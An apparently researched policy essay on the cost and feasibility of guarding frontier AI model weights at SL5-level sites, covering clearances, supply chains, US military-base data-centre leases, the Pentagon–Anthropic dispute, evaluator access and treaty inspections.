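A site that costs $10 billion a year costs about $27 million a day. If a software fault stops a training run across the whole site and the fix has to wait a day for approval, the developer loses as much as it would spend on a guard force like Y-12's in 12 weeks. If another 1.2% of the chips sat idle all year, the loss would equal the guards' annual cost. Hardware fails often, so technicians waiting for escorts could easily cause that much idle time unless the site keeps enough escorts on duty.

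Software repairs could also take much longer, because Thiergart and colleagues allow only tested and signed programs in the isolated areas that hold the weights. An engineer working outside such an area might try a fix every 10 minutes, or 30 in 5 hours. If each version took 4 hours to test and approve, 30 attempts would take 15 working days. Thiergart and colleagues don't say in their draft how long approval should take, and automated tests might make it much faster.

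Work can go faster elsewhere on the private network, where AI models can write and run experiments inside confined machines with few privileges, without full human review. This would help researchers test many ideas, but it would not help with a fault that appears only when the full model runs on thousands of accelerators.

### Working without the internet

Researchers at an isolated site can't download a new software library or ask an outside AI service for help. Anything they need from outside has to go through the staging area, where automated checks look for hidden attacks and people review anything suspicious. The draft applies this process to training data, code, images and even configuration files. Stricter checks are less likely to miss an attack, but they may leave reviewers with thousands of harmless files to examine.

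Isolation also makes some kinds of training harder. To teach a model to browse websites or use online services, the developer would have to build copies of them inside the facility or train those skills elsewhere. A model trained on copies might do worse on the real websites and services.

### Fewer suppliers

At SL5, RAND recommends that software and hardware come only from the company itself or from an extremely reliable source. The SL5 draft calls for developers to pass their security requirements down through several layers of subcontractors, and sometimes to rebuild critical components themselves. It also calls for several suppliers where possible, so that work can continue if one is compromised or goes bankrupt.

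Very few companies make leading accelerators, so a developer that rejects one of them may have no other supplier. IAPS found that AI data centres also depend on some components made in China, and recommends moving that production to more trusted countries. Until that happens, a buyer that avoids Chinese-made components will probably pay more and wait longer for ordinary items such as cooling and power equipment.

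### Who can get a clearance, and how long does it take?

A Top Secret clearance for a US contractor takes 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the final decision 126.

Official figures can look much better because they often cover only part of the process. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives an average of 57 days for Top Secret cases, but this covers only the fastest 90% of investigations and leaves out the time before and after them. If the two sources covered the same cases, the slowest tenth of investigations would average about 457 days ((97 − 0.9 × 57) / 0.1). The sources don't match exactly, but the calculation shows how much the slowest cases can matter to a company that needs one particular engineer. Investigations are getting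 faster, though. The Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q3)* shows the time for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, falling from 157 to 60 days.

An eight-month wait for clearance matches the highest 2026 estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. A new employee could still be waiting when anyone can download a model as good as the one they were hired to work on.

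Many foreign researchers can't get a Top Secret clearance, because the US government normally requires citizenship. Leading American AI companies employ many people from other countries, some of whom may be the only experts on an important part of a model. If a company moved its best models into a site that required government clearances, it would have to give those people other work or lose them, perhaps to a foreign competitor. More money wouldn't solve this, but faster naturalisation might help some of them.

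The private vetting in the SL5 draft doesn't require a government clearance, so a company could admit foreign researchers. It could also give people provisional access, with extra safeguards, while their checks are under way. But private investigators may struggle to check someone's background in another country. Nevo suggests that better screening may require exceptions to employment law, and cites the rules for nuclear power stations as a precedent.

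Builders are also in short supply. Plante Moran says that everyone who works on a SCIF must be a US citizen and that some need clearances. AI companies would compete for these builders with defence contractors, which, according to Area Development, generally have four to five years to bring their own SCIFs up to the updated ICD 705.

### Why one model may have to stay in one building

The SL5 draft requires each isolated store of weights to stay in one facility and limits outgoing data. These rules could prevent a developer from training one model across several sites.

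Each step of training works out how every weight should change. When several groups of accelerators share the work, they normally combine their results before the next step. There is one proposed change for each weight, so without compression the results are about as large as the model itself. If the model fills 2 terabytes and a step takes 10 seconds, a site has to send:

16 trillion bits / 10 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second

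A connection that fast could also carry the whole model out of the building in 10 seconds, so the developer can't strictly limit outgoing data while letting the sites train together in the usual way.

Couriers could easily carry 2 terabytes on encrypted drives, but the trip would take too long. With one delivery a day, the sites would combine their results once a day, while a normal training run would do so 8,640 times. Some training methods let groups of accelerators work separately for hundreds of steps, but daily deliveries would require them to work separately for thousands.

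The draft's speculative example of training by courier is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the approaches that worked more likely. This probably suits couriers better than other kinds of training, because each site can make many attempts on its own. The sites' copies of the model would still diverge during the day, and nobody knows how much this would worsen the finished model.

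If the rule stands, a developer needs one site large enough for its biggest training run. Such a site may be hard to find because large amounts of power are scarce, and a company might get five 200-megawatt connections sooner than one 1-gigawatt connection. A single site is also easier to disable than several. Thiergart and colleagues list the rule's effect on training as an open question and ask for evidence on the security of long-distance lines and for new training methods.

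### Why planning has to start years ahead

A developer can hire guards in months, but it can't easily add a continuous shielded enclosure to a hall full of running machines. IAPS found that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm that advises landlords, warns that upgrading an existing SCIF to the new ICD 705 may cost more than completely rebuilding it. An ordinary data centre would probably need even more work, and the developer might have to shut down its chips during construction.

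The SL5 Task Force has set target dates of 2028 or 2029. If a site takes one year to design and two to build, a company has to start by the end of 2026 to meet even the later date. New chip security features can also take three years. Companies are already building many of the data centres they will use in 2029, so they are deciding now whether those buildings can ever meet SL5.

The Task Force's goal is to switch to SL5 within six months (about 180 days), but the average Top Secret clearance takes 243 days. A company that relied on government clearances would therefore have to apply for them before it knew whether it needed them.

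Secure government projects can also run very late. The Department of Energy set the budget and schedule for a new uranium processing plant at Y-12 in 2018. It now expects to finish in January 2032, for $10.35 billion, and blames labour shortages, late equipment, inflation and its optimistic planning, among other things. A data centre should be easier to build than a uranium plant, but it could have all of these problems.

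There is also a case for waiting, because Thiergart and colleagues expect to change their first draft significantly and ICD 705 may need updating too. A company that builds now could end up with an expensive building that meets the wrong standard. This is a good reason to delay the most specialised features, but a weaker reason to delay everything, since extra land, continuous walls and space for shielding would probably be useful under any version of the standards.

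### RAND's experts disagree about the price

RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Their estimates of the benefits and costs of these measures varied widely.

Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or not worth it. RAND suggests that better software could ease the conflict by letting many people use a model without being able to copy it.

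The experts also had what RAND calls a "heated debate" about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful protection and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm it without stopping theft. The two sides may have had different uses in mind, since a limit that is barely noticeable during training could severely disrupt a popular public service.

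Whether strict security protects a developer's lead depends heavily on how much it slows research. In an invented example, a theft would take six months off the lead, and strict security cuts the chance of a theft this year from 50% to 10%. Security then saves 0.4 × 6, or 2.4 months, on average. A 20% slowdown would lose the same 2.4 months over the year, so security is worth having only if it slows research by less than that. A 10% slowdown would lose 1.2 months, while a 30% slowdown would lose 3.6, and the developer would then keep more of its lead by accepting the risk of theft.

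Nobody has good measurements of either the slowdown or the reduction in risk, so experts can reasonably disagree. The example also covers only the developer's lead. If thieves could use the model to attack hospitals or power grids, the public might want strict security even with a 30% slowdown. Nevo points out that companies bear only a fraction of such harm, and that a company that spends heavily on security can fall behind competitors that don't. Companies will therefore tend to favour less protection than the public needs.

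### Should developers guard only the most dangerous models?

A developer can avoid much of the expense and delay by guarding only a few models. The SL5 draft applies to "covered models", whose abilities exceed a threshold that the developer sets. People who don't work on those models could work in ordinary offices, foreign researchers could continue with less sensitive models, and customers would notice little difference. RAND also accepts that protection could vary with a model's assessed risk.

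The main objection is that a developer may not know how dangerous a model is until it has trained it. By then the weights have spent months in an ordinary data centre, and a spy may already have copied them. Moving the model to a guarded site would then protect only later versions. RAND mentions the partial solution of applying the stronger measures by default to potentially risky models until someone has assessed them. The developer would then need a guarded site large enough for training, which is the most expensive kind. It would also have an incentive to set a high threshold for calling a model potentially risky, because the stronger measures would slow its work.

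Nevo proposes preparing the protection without using all of it immediately. He estimates that full-scale SL5 sites would need tens of billions of dollars, though he doesn't separate the cost of security from that of the chips and buildings. If the estimates above are roughly right, most of the money would buy computing that the country might want anyway. The developer could build in the walls and shielding during construction, and delay the searches, isolation and slow approvals until a model justified them. This seems better than adopting every measure now or none, because walls and shielding are hard to add later and the delayed measures are the ones that slow research most.

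His small pilot sites could also serve as "emergency" facilities for models that turn out to be dangerous after training. They would be cheaper and quicker to build than full-scale sites. But they could only run models, not train them, so a developer that moved a dangerous model into one would have to stop training it or continue training it in a building it had just judged insufficiently secure.

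## Are the AI data centres planned on military bases guarded in this sense?

Judging by the published terms, the planned data centres will mostly not be guarded in this sense. The US Army and Air Force are leasing spare land to private companies, which will build, own and run the data centres. Those companies also appear to be responsible for most of the security, and the Air Force prefers the sites to be outside its fences. The military's computers may be better protected than the commercial chips in the same complex.

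### What the government is offering

On 19 November 2026 the Army invited companies to lease land at nine installations, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). Under the terms reported in Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026), the leases last 25 years, and the Army may extend them. If the public grid fails, a site must restore its power within an hour and keep it for at least 14 days. Bids are due by 18 January 2027.

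The Army would prefer proposals that include both a power station and a data centre. It would accept a power station alone, but not a data centre alone. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the solicitation: "Proposals for a data center-only will not be considered."

This is the Army's second offer of land for data centres. The first, in January 2026, covered four installations, and developers have now been chosen for two of them. The Air Force began its own search in October 2025. *以土地换算力*, a Chinese article by 李 that draws partly on the *Financial Times*, reports that the Air Force later added three bases in Alaska.

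The Energy Department has offered land at four of its nuclear and research sites. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026) warns that building there may be slower than building on private land, because the department first has to weigh the environment, the interests of local communities and tribes, and its own need for the land. One of the four sites is at Oak Ridge, where Y-12 is also located, but a data centre there would not automatically get Y-12's guards.

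| Programme | Sites | Main terms | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, first offer | Fort Bliss and Fort Hood (Texas), Fort Bragg (North Carolina), Dugway (Utah) | 50-year lease for a commercial data centre | Developers chosen for Fort Bliss and Dugway |
| Army, second offer | Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Fort McCoy, Fort Rucker, Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Pine Bluff Arsenal, and the Blue Grass, Sierra and Tooele depots | 25-year lease; power station required, data centre preferred | Open for bids |
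| Air Force | Arnold, Davis-Monthan, Edwards, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst and Robins; later three bases in Alaska | Long lease; over 100 megawatts and at least $500 million | Proposals |
| Energy Department | Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah, Savannah River | Lease of department land | Solicitations issued |

### Fort Bliss and Dugway

The most advanced projects are at Fort Bliss, beside the city of El Paso, and Dugway Proving Ground, in the Utah desert. According to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), the investment firm Carlyle would get about 1,384 acres to develop at Fort Bliss. CyrusOne, a data centre company owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, would get about 1,201 acres at Dugway. The Army expects Fort Bliss to start operating in the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027, and Dugway two years later.

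In March the Army described the choice as conditional, with leases still to be negotiated. By December, In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* had reported that Carlyle had leased the Fort Bliss land.

The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Fort Bliss would start with about 100 megawatts of computing and need 3 gigawatts of electricity by 2029. The local utility's entire generating capacity is about 2.9 gigawatts. An Army official said the target opening date was the end of 2027, slightly later than the fiscal-year date.

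Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* gives Dugway's capacity as 1 gigawatt and the combined cost of the two projects as $4 billion. That $4 billion can't be the full price of 4 gigawatts of AI computing. If a gigawatt costs about $50 billion, mostly for chips, even the first 100 megawatts at Fort Bliss would cost $5 billion. The $4 billion probably covers a first phase, or buildings that tenants would fill with their own machines.

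Carlyle would use most of the Fort Bliss capacity for its own business. The military would have a portion that The Texas Tribune calls "more secure". Bisnow reports that the Army will be entitled to a percentage of the capacity at each of the two sites.

### What the military wants from the projects

In its *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), the U.S. Army said its aim for the first offer was to "maximize the financial return" from land it isn't using. It can take the rent in cash, services or both. Each project has to be viable without any money or commitment from the Army.

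Electricity matters more in the later offers. The U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience* describes a June 2026 request for power stations at seven installations, meant to give them a resilient, independent supply. Cook reports that new Pentagon rules will require most bases to be able to run for three months without outside supplies. A data centre helps pay for a power station because it buys so much electricity. The Air Force also wants first refusal, during a grid failure, on any power generated on its land.

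Military computing is the third aim, at least for the Army. But the U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* says that the data centres will mainly serve commercial customers and that the Air Force doesn't currently plan to use them.

Officials also make a security argument. Major General Curtis Taylor, the commander of Fort Bliss, told reporters that data centres are essential to military power and that "we have to protect those servers", which makes bases a useful place for them. His examples included the database of soldiers' pay. That is a reason to keep the Army's own data on a base, but whether a commercial tenant's model is also safer there depends on the lease and how the site is run.

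### Who controls the gate?

The Air Force will try to "move the fence" by building a new perimeter so that people can reach the data centre without passing through base security. Construction workers and operators would have to meet the base's entry requirements only if the location made a separate entrance impractical.

This lets technicians get to a broken machine without queuing at a military gate, and the Air Force doesn't have to admit thousands of builders to an active base. But the data centre loses the most obvious benefit of being on a base, the checks at its gate. Even where visitors pass through the gate, the usual checks look mainly for criminal records, warrants and links to terrorism. They are much lighter than the investigation for a security clearance, and a foreign state's recruit with a clean record would probably pass.

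The Army leaves more to the bidder. DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations* reports that each bidder for the first offer had to submit a plan for dealing with cyber, physical and supply chain risks. The developer also appears to be responsible for perimeter fencing and police protection, according to an ambiguously worded summary by the consultancy Strategic Partnerships. The U.S. Army's June notice for power stations lists "securing" the site among the lessee's tasks. Its January notice for data centres has almost the same list but omits that word, so it is less certain who is responsible for the guards there.

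A security plan can describe anything from a night watchman to a trained armed force. The published summaries don't give the response time, the number of guards or the kind of attackers the guards must be able to stop. Without these details, nobody can do the calculation engineers use at nuclear sites.

The base's own police might help, but they could be too far away to respond quickly. A patrol 10 kilometres away, driving at 100 kilometres an hour, needs 6 minutes to reach the data centre's fence. The SCIF rules allow only 5 minutes for the whole response where secret material is in the open. If the Fort Bliss plot were square, its fence would be about 9.5 kilometres long, so the patrol might have further to travel after reaching it. A developer who wanted a fast response would need guards on site.

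The plot is also at the edge of the base. In May 2026 Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, wrote to the Army secretary about its security. In *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center* (Escobar, 2026), she wrote that Army representatives had said the anti-terrorism and force protection assessments weren't finished. She asked for a classified briefing on the threats and how the Army would deal with them. The Army had therefore chosen the site and the developer before it finished assessing how to protect the site.

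Doran and colleagues, lawyers at Perkins Coie, note that leases of federal land give the agency a right to inspect, usually a broader one than a private landlord has. The Army could use this right to check the locks, alarms and guards, but it would need a standard to check them against.

### Tenants and model weights

Neither the Army's January notice nor the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025) mentions model weights or sets rules about which customers the developer may accept. The Air Force offers its land for "private commercial data center use". Stricter terms could appear in the Army's sample lease, whose main clauses bidders can't negotiate, or in a winning bidder's security plan.

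In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to lease federal sites to companies building frontier AI data centres. His order called for cyber, physical and supply chain security standards at those sites that would cover AI model weights. DefenseScoop reports that President Trump revoked Biden's order in his own 2025 order on data centres, which led to the current offers.

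Federal security rules can still apply if the government becomes a customer. Doran and colleagues explain that federal contracts typically require physical and information security controls, incident reporting and audits. Many defence contractors also need certification of their cybersecurity practices. But these requirements come with a government contract and mainly protect the government's information, so a company training its own model in another hall at Fort Bliss might not have to meet any of them.

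That company could still protect itself by renting a whole building, putting up hardened walls inside it and hiring its own guards. It would have to do much of this anyway to reach SL3 or SL4 on RAND's scale. A base could be a good place for such a building because it has plenty of land for extra fences and a single large site. But the developer would have to pay for the protection and plan it before construction starts.

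### The dispute over Chinese parts

In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment by Representative Cory Mills to the annual defence bill. *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026), a Newsmax article reposted on the forum Free Republic, describes the version the House passed in July. That version would bar companies that lease military land from installing or running data centre equipment with certain foreign-made circuit boards, advanced semiconductors and other components. The Pentagon would decide which places of manufacture were a security risk.

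Mills said the rule would protect bases and help American businesses. Quesada (2026) reports in *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components* that the American circuit board makers' association praised the rule and said its members were ready to build trusted supply chains. Those members would also gain sales from the rule.

The Army objected to limits on Chinese parts. A senior official told reporters that the limits could make the data centres difficult to build and deter investors, because American factories don't yet make some of the necessary components, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026). By July the Army was warning that the House measure endangered more than $1.3 billion of planned private investment.

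Guards can do little about tampered parts, so it makes sense to control where the parts come from. But an immediate ban could push the projects onto private land, where the same parts would still be legal. A phased ban, starting with the components that handle unencrypted data or control other machines, would remove some of the risk without requiring factories that don't exist yet.

*US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out* (Alper, 2026) reports that members of both parties introduced a separate bill in September to keep Chinese optical transceivers, which send data through fibre-optic cables, out of sensitive government systems. The bill would restrict what the federal government installs in its own systems, so it probably wouldn't reach a commercial tenant's machines on a base, whereas the Mills amendment would.

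Neither measure had become law by early December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a draft without a bill number on 8 December. The previous year's act already has a rule about data centres on bases, but it concerns energy. It requires the defence secretary to ensure that energy and usage requirements are considered for these data centres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

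### How classified clouds differ

The US government already runs commercial AI models in places with explicit security rules. In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for Top Secret work. The same year, Palantir and Amazon made Anthropic's Claude available on a cloud approved for information up to Secret.

The Defense Department sorts cloud services by "impact level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, and its hardware must be separate from that of customers outside the federal government. Level 6 covers Secret information. Its machines connect to the military's Secret network instead of the internet, the building must have approval for classified work, and administrators must be US citizens with clearances. The government must authorise a Level 6 system before anyone uses it, so a company can't claim the level just by writing its own plan.

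These rules exist to protect the government's data, but they also protect any weights stored on the same machines. They don't protect copies that the developer keeps in ordinary commercial data centres. Level 6 also isn't equivalent to SL5. It was designed for running finished software for cleared users, which is much easier to isolate than a company's research.

Explicit rules can also fail. The Pentagon required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft got around this by having American "digital escorts" enter commands for engineers in China and elsewhere who maintained Pentagon cloud systems. The escorts often lacked the skill to judge what the commands did. Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, report that the arrangement lasted nearly a decade and that top Pentagon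 officials said they hadn't known about it. A law signed in December 2025 bans engineers in China and other adversary countries from this work.

The same thing could happen at a data centre on a base. A cloud engineer or equipment supplier might maintain the machines remotely from another country, without ever passing the base's guards. To address theft seriously, a lease would therefore have to cover remote access as well as physical security.

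### Projects in other countries

Some American allies set the security requirement first and then chose a company to meet it. In 2024 Australia announced a Top Secret cloud for its intelligence agencies and military, which Amazon will build for at least 2 billion Australian dollars. The cloud will have its own data centres at undisclosed locations. In 2025 the German armed forces' IT company, BWI, ordered an air-gapped version of Google's cloud to run in its own data centres.

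In the Australian and German projects, the government is the customer, so it can decide who enters and which machines may connect. The US military is offering land on its bases to companies that will mostly serve other customers. The Australian and German projects are a better example of how to protect secrets, but they are meant for government work, and neither would give a private developer enough computing power to train its next leading model. The US base projects could provide enough, but so far they have no comparable security terms.

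### Objections near the bases

Residents near Fort Bliss worry about water, air pollution and electricity bills, and most local opposition has little to do with stolen models. The Army rates El Paso's water risk as "extremely high", and officials told The Texas Tribune that gas turbines were the most likely source of power. Ralph Carrasco, who lives nearby and campaigns against the project, told In These Times that local people would get "the bulk of the damage, with no compensation".

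The Army replies that the data centre will be "water neutral" and won't affect residents' bills, and that it will complete an environmental review before construction. The Army hasn't explained in detail how the site would replace the water it uses. 李 reports that the Army is encouraging Carlyle to look into new wells for El Paso's desalination plant. The Army asks developers of the November sites to avoid aquifers and prefer sources such as recycled industrial water.

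Opposition is also growing nationally. Cook cites an August poll in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area, and reports that the advocacy group Veterans for Public Lands wants a pause on building them on public land. In These Times reports that 46 of 47 local or state ballot measures restricting data centres passed in November. Critics in that article argue that the government is using national security to override such objections, and that the public can hardly get onto a base to see what is happening. E&E News' *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* reports that a House committee added language to its defence spending bill to scrutinise the data centres.

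Secrecy could make this argument worse. Escobar complained in May that the Army treated details of power, water and infrastructure as too preliminary to discuss, while planning to finish the environmental review within the year. The Army has good reason to keep guard schedules and alarm layouts secret, but little reason to hide how much water a site will use.

Escobar asked the Army to move the data centre further into Fort Bliss, which is larger than Rhode Island. That would put noise and fumes further from residents' homes and give guards more time to notice someone crossing the base on foot. Army representatives told her that sites further in weren't viable because they could interfere with training and testing.

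## Who gains power over AI when the state guards the computers?

Moving a data centre deeper into a military base puts more soldiers around the machines. They can keep out thieves and spies, but they could also keep out the company's own engineers if their commander ordered it. Before a developer accepts the state's protection, it has to consider what the state itself could do with the site.

### Three ways to run a guarded site

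A company can hire private guards for a site on its own land. It can lease state land, as the Army and Air Force are now offering, and run the site itself. Or the state can own and operate the site, as Nevo proposes for full-scale SL5 centres. The entries below are judgements about how each arrangement would normally work.

| | Company site, private guards | Company site on state land | State-run site |
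|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides who enters? | The company | The company at its own door; the landlord too, if visitors pass its gate | The state |
| Who can switch it off? | The company or its power supplier | Also the landlord, if it controls the power or the road | The state |
| Who can copy the weights? | Company staff with approval | Company staff with approval | State staff, unless the developer keeps the key |
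| How could the state commandeer it? | By legal order, or by force from outside | The same, but with troops nearby | It already has control and needs only to ignore its agreement with the developer |

The state can put legal pressure on a company in all three cases. The US Defense Production Act, for example, lets the government direct private industry for national defence. But at a private site the government needs the company's staff to cooperate, and the company can go to court before anyone hands anything over. At a state-run site, the company might have to sue to regain access.

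A site on state land could be close to either extreme. If it has its own fence and entrance, as the Air Force prefers, the company controls who enters. If everyone has to pass through the base, a commander who closes the gate in an emergency also shuts out the company's technicians.

### Why a company might want the state's help

Intelligence agencies know about attacks that never become public, and government investigators can check job applicants against files that private employers can't see. Soldiers and police can also lawfully use force in ways that private guards can't. For example, a US company generally may not shoot down or jam a drone, even over its own building.

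RAND thinks full SL5 will probably require help from the national security community. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) similarly expects that companies at SL4 and SL5 may need advice and support from their country's intelligence and security agencies.

These arguments support government help, but they don't require the government to own the site or control who enters it. An agency can warn a company about a spy, or vet its staff, without running the building. American nuclear power stations already combine private ownership and private armed guards with government rules and inspections. The case for a state-run site is strongest if the expected attacker is a foreign military, because private guards have little chance against one.

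### Why state control worries people

A state that runs the site can classify what happens there. Staff who see a model doing something illegal or dangerous may then be unable to tell anyone outside, and voters may not know that the model exists.

State control could also concentrate power. O'Gara and colleagues warn that AI could give power to a small number of people, for example by helping autocratic governments carry out widespread surveillance. A government that wants to spy on its own citizens normally needs thousands of officials, some of whom may refuse or talk to journalists. It would need far fewer if an AI model did most of the work in a building that only cleared staff could enter. There is no known case of this at a guarded AI site, but there is evidence of a government pressing an AI company to drop its limits on such uses.

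### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

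On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it.

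Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had explained the refusal the day before in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also thought that current models weren't reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. He called the two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

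The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses its tools, within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also feared that the software might fail in combat. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) quotes him asking what would happen if "some refusal happened" in the next fight and left troops at risk. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for any exception to the two limits. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system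 that operations depend on.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under a different law. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

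Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### Who controlled the model during the dispute?

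The Pentagon's first justification was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that it couldn't. Once a copy runs on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it, and cannot see what users ask. Anthropic's two limits on military use were only promises in a contract. Claude's training might still make it refuse some requests, but someone with full access to the weights could remove much of that training.

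Any developer whose model runs at a state-run site is in roughly this position, and its main remaining source of influence is the next model. The court explained that Claude can't receive updates like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. A developer that also trained its models at a state-run site could lose that influence too, because the state would already have each new model.

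The dispute shows how far a government may go to remove a company's limits, and why it matters who holds the weights. Anthropic could refuse partly because the government didn't have the company's future models. By April the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on a new model, Mythos. The dispute doesn't prove that guarding causes such pressure, since the Pentagon wasn't guarding Anthropic's training sites and mainly used its power as a customer.

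### Letting outsiders examine a guarded model

Independent evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and hidden flaws. Guards and secrecy can make this testing harder, and a company worried about theft may limit evaluators to sending the model questions and reading its answers.

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish consider access to only a model's answers too weak for a good audit. With such access, an evaluator has to find bad behaviour largely by trial and error. Most research into how a model works internally also requires gradients, which measure how a small change in each internal number would affect the result. But the Meta and Mistral leaks show the danger of simply giving outsiders the weights.

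One proposal is to bring evaluators into a SCIF, a shielded, guarded room where they could work freely with the full model. They would hand over their phones at the door and couldn't take a flash drive or even paper in or out. A less strict option is a locked-down laptop that has no USB ports or printer connection and only displays work running on the company's machines.

Someone could still photograph the laptop's screen, but if each photograph captured 5 kilobytes, stealing a 2-terabyte model would take 400 million photographs, or almost 13 years at one per second. A description of a new training method might fit in a single photograph, though, so the laptop protects weights much better than ideas.

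Volkov and colleagues think such rooms could be cost-effective in AI hubs and universities, where the rooms would also help academics study leading models. But they leave open whether working in one would cut an evaluator's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten. Keeping a copy of the weights in every room would also create many more copies to guard. It seems safer to bring evaluators to the developer's site, or to connect a secure room to it through a link that limits outgoing data.

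Even after a facility is secured, someone must decide who may use it. At a state-run site, evaluators would probably need government clearances, which take months and exclude most foreigners. Officials could also refuse entry to a critic or classify an embarrassing result. The developer and the state should agree on who has a right to enter, and what those people may publish, before the model is moved there. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that, in the longer term, new chip features could let outsiders run sophisticated tests without direct access to the weights.

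### Why are AI chips on a base harder to inspect?

If countries agreed to limit AI development, each would want to check that the others were complying. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Inspectors who come to a military base to count chips might also see weapons, radar or troop movements. A state with honest motives might refuse an inspection to protect those secrets, and its rivals couldn't tell whether it was cheating.

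Inspectors may also need to look beyond the declared machine hall. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second. At full speed, the time needed to reach the limit is:

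With 16 chips: 10²⁴ / (16 × 989 trillion) = 63 million seconds, or about two years

With 1,000 chips: 10²⁴ / (1,000 × 989 trillion) = 1 million seconds, or about 12 days

Chips never train at full speed, but even at 40% of it, 1,000 of them would need only about a month. They would fill about 14 racks of 72 chips each, which a state could easily hide in an ordinary building on a large base.

### Declared sites and agreed inspections

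Countries could reduce this problem by declaring their AI sites and agreeing in advance what inspectors may see. Military secrecy doesn't rule this out. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year until 2020. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats such limited, highly structured inspections as a possible model for data centres. Inspectors could check the chips' serial numbers against a declared inventory.

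The separate fence and entrance that the Air Force prefers would make such visits much easier, because inspectors could reach the data centre without crossing the base.

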